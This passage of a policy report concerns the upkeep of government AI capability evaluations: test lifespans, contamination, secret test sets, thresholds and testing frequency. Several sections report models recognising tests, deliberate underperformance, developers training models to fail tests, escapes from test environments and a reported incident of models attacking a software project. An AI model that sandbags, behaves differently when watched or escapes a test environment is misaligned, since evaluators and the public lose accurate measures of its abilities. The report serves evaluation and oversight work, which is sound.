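| Horizon doubles every | Time until the horizon reaches 16 hours | Months of use left after building |
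|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 32 months | 23 |
| 4 months | 16 months | 7 |

Halving the doubling time cuts the test's useful life by more than two-thirds, because the test takes just as long to build. If the test cost $5 million, IFP's figure for a TELOS benchmark, each month of use would cost about $220,000 at the slower pace and $710,000 at the faster one.

UK AISI revised its estimated doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7, which shows how easily a plan like this can go wrong. An agency that had started building an evaluation based on the earlier figure would have expected to use it for 23 months, but at the new rate it would get about ten.

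The test remains useful when the horizon reaches 16 hours, because the best model still fails half of the hardest tasks. If the best model's odds of success double each time the horizon doubles, it will succeed at 80% of these tasks after two more doublings. But by then the agency has only a few tasks to measure the top of the test's range, and it can no longer tell a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

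Adding longer tasks would keep the test useful for longer, but it is expensive. To get two years of use at the faster pace, the agency would need the hardest tasks to take about 300 hours, nearly two months of full-time work. Timing three experts on each of ten such tasks would take 9,000 hours and cost $900,000 at $100 an hour, compared with $48,000 for ten 16-hour tasks. Building the test faster is more cost-effective. If the agency finished in four months instead of nine, the original test would have 12 months of use left instead of seven.

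### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. It often happens unintentionally, because people post questions and solutions online and developers train on much of what is there. Suppose a model can solve half of a test's items, and a fifth of the items have leaked. If it gets all the leaked items right and half of the rest, it scores 60% instead of 50%.

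An evaluator can look for this by keeping some items private and comparing scores on the private and public sets. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, required this of new benchmarks when it invited proposals in early 2025. The check needs many items. With 100 in each set, a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the evaluator would need nearly 200 in each for that gap to be statistically significant.

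SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs that CAISI included in its assessment of GLM-5.2, had two faults. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores increasingly reflected how much a model had seen of the software projects the bugs came from. OpenAI also found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions. The first fault raised scores and the second lowered them, so a plateau on this test would not show whether models had stopped improving.

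A developer's access to a test can cast doubt on its model's score even when nobody has shown that the model trained on the test. Open Philanthropy points out that OpenAI ran the test that produced the 25% score on FrontierMath, used far more computing power than earlier attempts, and had access to the benchmark. OpenAI may have kept the problems out of training, but outsiders had no way to check.

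### What secrecy costs

A sequestered test set, which the evaluator keeps from developers and the public, slows contamination but does not stop it, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the developer's computers. An agency can ask the developer to delete its logs or run the model on government machines, but either arrangement takes time to negotiate.

Keeping a test secret also hides its mistakes. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and leaked items. People could document these problems because nearly all the benchmarks were public. A secret test probably has similar faults, but far fewer people are able to notice them.

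Suppose 8% of the answers in a secret test's answer key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will score 92%. If the government has decided to act at 95%, a perfect model will never trigger action, and officials who see one model after another stop at 92% may conclude that progress has stalled.

Two checks would catch much of this without publishing anything. The agency can pay cleared experts who did not write the test to take it without seeing the key. It can also search for items that strong models fail more often than weak ones, which often means the key is wrong. Someone then has to read the models' work. IFP notes that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out, among other things, whether it failed because of a flawed question. This has to be done in every round of testing, and few people have both the clearance and the expertise to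 do it.

### Old methods and models that hold back

A score can also be too low because the testers' methods are out of date. Small token budgets understate the capabilities of the newest models most, so a series of tests that keeps the same budget to make results comparable becomes more misleading each year. Larger budgets cost more, and UK AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

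Governments should probably keep two series of results, one from a fixed set-up and one in which testers use the best methods they know. The gap between the two would measure how misleading the fixed series has become. But the second series could easily cost several times as much as the first.

An evaluation result can come to understate what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use the model after its release. Open Philanthropy asked which of these improvements should prompt evaluators to retest a model. Retesting matters most for open-weight models, since attackers can keep using them with new tools for years.

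Models may also notice that they are in a test. In its December 2025 trends report, UK AISI found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but it found no evidence yet of models doing so on their own. The leading models have changed since then. In October 2026 the institute reported that when it replayed its July incident, newer Claude models attacked the software project less often but said more often that they were being tested. The attacks may have declined because the newer models behave better, or only because they are better at recognising a test.

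If a model recognises that its capabilities are being tested but still performs as well as it can, the recognition does little harm, because the evaluator is trying to measure its best performance. Deliberate underperformance is much more serious. A developer could also cause it by training a model to do badly on a test that might delay its release. Open Philanthropy listed as open questions how hard this would be to detect and whether further training by the evaluator would reliably restore the ability.

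Comparing each score with the score a general index predicts is a partial check here too. If a model does very well on ordinary biology but very badly on pathogens, its developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data, which is a reasonable precaution, or the model may be deliberately underperforming. Evaluators can look for clues in the model's written reasoning, but this may get harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

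### Thresholds that no longer fit

A capability threshold can go out of date even if the test attached to it still works. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers with published safety policies, and its first edition, in August 2024, found capability thresholds in every policy it covered. Some developers have since revised their policies. A company may revise a threshold because it has learned something, or because its next model would cross the old threshold. Outsiders can judge which reason applies only if the company explains the change and keeps reporting results against the old threshold for a while.

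Governments' thresholds can also become outdated. The health ministry set its threshold for round-the-clock monitoring at 25%, the break-even rate if gangs make 100 attempts a year. If cheap models let them make 1,000, the break-even rate falls to 2.5%.

Meanwhile the ministry has bought its offline backups, and gangs now destroy the backups 10% of the time instead of 70%. That cuts their overall success rate from 15% to about 2%, so the monitoring is not quite worth buying. If a new model then raises the chance of crossing the network unnoticed from 50% to 90%, the overall rate rises to about 4%, and the monitoring pays for itself. An official still waiting for the overall rate to reach 25% would never buy it, because even a gang that always crossed the network unnoticed would succeed only 4.3% of the time. The ministry should redo this calculation whenever its defences or the gangs' costs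 change.

### Can a test run for many years?

IFP's budget for CAISI assumes that its tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". If so, CAISI could hire most of its engineers early and move them to other work, such as running the tests, once the first wave of tests is built.

The assumption looks badly wrong for tests of what the best models can barely do. The 16-hour test gives between seven and 23 months of use, and Zero Energy is already useful only for testing weaker models. If CAISI has to keep replacing such tests, its builders have to keep building, and it needs other people to run the tests. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so keeping twenty builders would cost $7 million a year.

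It could hold for some other tests, though:

- Tests in which the right behaviour stays the same as models improve. One of IFP's examples is checking whether a Chinese model repeats Communist Party propaganda. The topics need refreshing, but a better model does not make the question obsolete.
- Tests of models that are well behind the best. A set of tasks too easy for GPT-6.2 Astra could be useful for years in measuring models small enough to run on a phone.
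- Tests that use new data each time, such as the unseen datasets in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, or predictions about clinical trials that have not finished.
- Tests of reliability. A hospital may care whether a model misreads one scan in a hundred or one in a thousand, and a test with enough scans can still tell these apart when every model scores above 95%.

The software that runs a test also stays useful for longer than the tasks. An agency that has built a good system for running models, recording what they do and marking the results can keep it while replacing all the tasks.

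### What upkeep involves

An agency can replace part of a test at regular intervals instead of waiting for the whole test to fail. Suppose a test has 500 items that cost $2,000 each to write and check. Replacing a quarter of them every six months would cost $500,000 a year, half of what the original test cost. Every item would be replaced within two years, so a leaked item could distort the scores for no longer than that.

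The items kept from the old version link it to the new one and preserve the time series. Random errors in these links are tolerable. If each replacement adds an error of 0.2 units of ability, four replacements add about 0.4, because independent errors partly cancel out. On CAISI's scale, that is a little over a month of progress. Leaks are much worse because they all inflate measured ability. If they inflate it by 0.9 units at each replacement, the total after four is 3.6 units, or about 11 months of false progress. The shared items need the strictest secrecy because they have been in use longest and are therefore the most likely to have leaked.

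Retesting old models provides a second link and is the only good way to find out how a change in the test has affected scores. UK AISI needed to do this in the autumn. It had paused its riskiest cyber tests after its July incident, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter rules it brought in before resuming most of its testing around the start of October. A model that scores lower under the new rules may be weaker, or it may only lack the tools that earlier models could download. Running one of the spring's models under the new rules would show which explanation is right.

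The computing needed to run old models can be cheap. The fastest run on Zero Energy cost about $50, and at that price ten runs of an old model would cost about $500. Access is harder because developers withdraw old models. An agency should therefore keep a few open-weight models on its own machines as permanent references, since developers can't change or withdraw those copies.

Making tasks harder in steps prevents scores from jumping suddenly from zero to full marks. The ministry's engineers could build four versions of their imitation hospital, starting with a basic one and adding alarms, then a better-protected records server, then human defenders. Different models would fail at different levels, so the scores would stay informative for longer. However, someone has to check that each level is possible. If experts cannot find a way through a level themselves, as happened with Zero Energy,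 a model may fail only because no way exists.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide at the start when they will revise or retire a test. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models score close together but well below the maximum. A stagnant test may become useful again after the next advance in AI, so a test should be retired only when the top scores are both close together and high. Setting this rule in advance also makes it harder for officials to drop a test just because its results have become awkward. When the agency retires harmless items, it can publish them so that outsiders can look for mistakes, but items about pathogens would have to stay secret.

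All of this needs experts who are available at short notice. Open Philanthropy expected its benchmark grants to run for six months to two years, but at the faster pace, the 16-hour test would stay useful for less time than a two-year project takes. A standing contract that pays biologists or security engineers for a steady supply of new items would save the months that agencies spend on tendering. Under IFP's formula, CAISI gets about $7 million a year for all outside contracts and grants, which would pay for a fair number of part-time experts if little of it is needed for other work. The agency should still bring in new people regularly, since the same ten experts will tend to write the same kinds of question.

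### How often to test

Governments have mostly planned their tests around releases, which made sense when a developer finished a model, released it and left it alone. Developers now change models repeatedly after release, and some of the danger arises before release. In guidance published on 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, particularly because risks now emerge while a model is still in development. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as addressing gaps that appear during training and evaluation cycles. For example, an evaluation scheduled for the week before release would have come too late to prevent the summer's escapes from test environments.

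The institute wants to develop the missing practices together with companies and its American counterpart, and is not asking for legal requirements. OpenAI, one of those companies, used stronger language in a paper published two weeks earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI may not mean that governments should require it. But such documentation would be weak without recent measurements of the partly trained model, so testing would have to begin during training. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists controls on training and on companies' internal use of models among the gaps in the law.

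How often a government should test depends on how fast models improve and how long it needs to respond. If time horizons double every four months, a government that tests twice a year could find that they have grown 2.8-fold since the last test. Suppose the health ministry wants its offline backups in place before models can do eight-hour attacks, and installing them takes six months. It has to order them by the time the horizon reaches 2.8 hours. If it tests only every three months, it could learn of this three months late, so it should order them at 1.7 hours, even though the evidence for acting is weaker at that point.

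A fixed testing schedule assumes smooth progress, but Zero Energy shows that progress can be very uneven. Evaluators should therefore also run a full round of tests whenever a new base model or powerful new tools appear, or the price of running a model falls sharply.

For smaller updates, an agency could run a short automated screen every week. The threshold for an alarm would have to be strict. If each screen had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, there would be a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and officials would soon stop paying attention. A 0.1% chance per screen would lower the yearly figure to about 5%, but the screen would then miss small improvements. The screen should also use questions that the agency doesn't need to keep secret, because sending secret questions to a developer every week is likely to leak them.

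A weekly screen works only on models the agency can access. It would catch a change to a product on public sale even if the developer never mentioned it. For a model that a company is still training or using only internally, the agency has to rely on the company to report changes.
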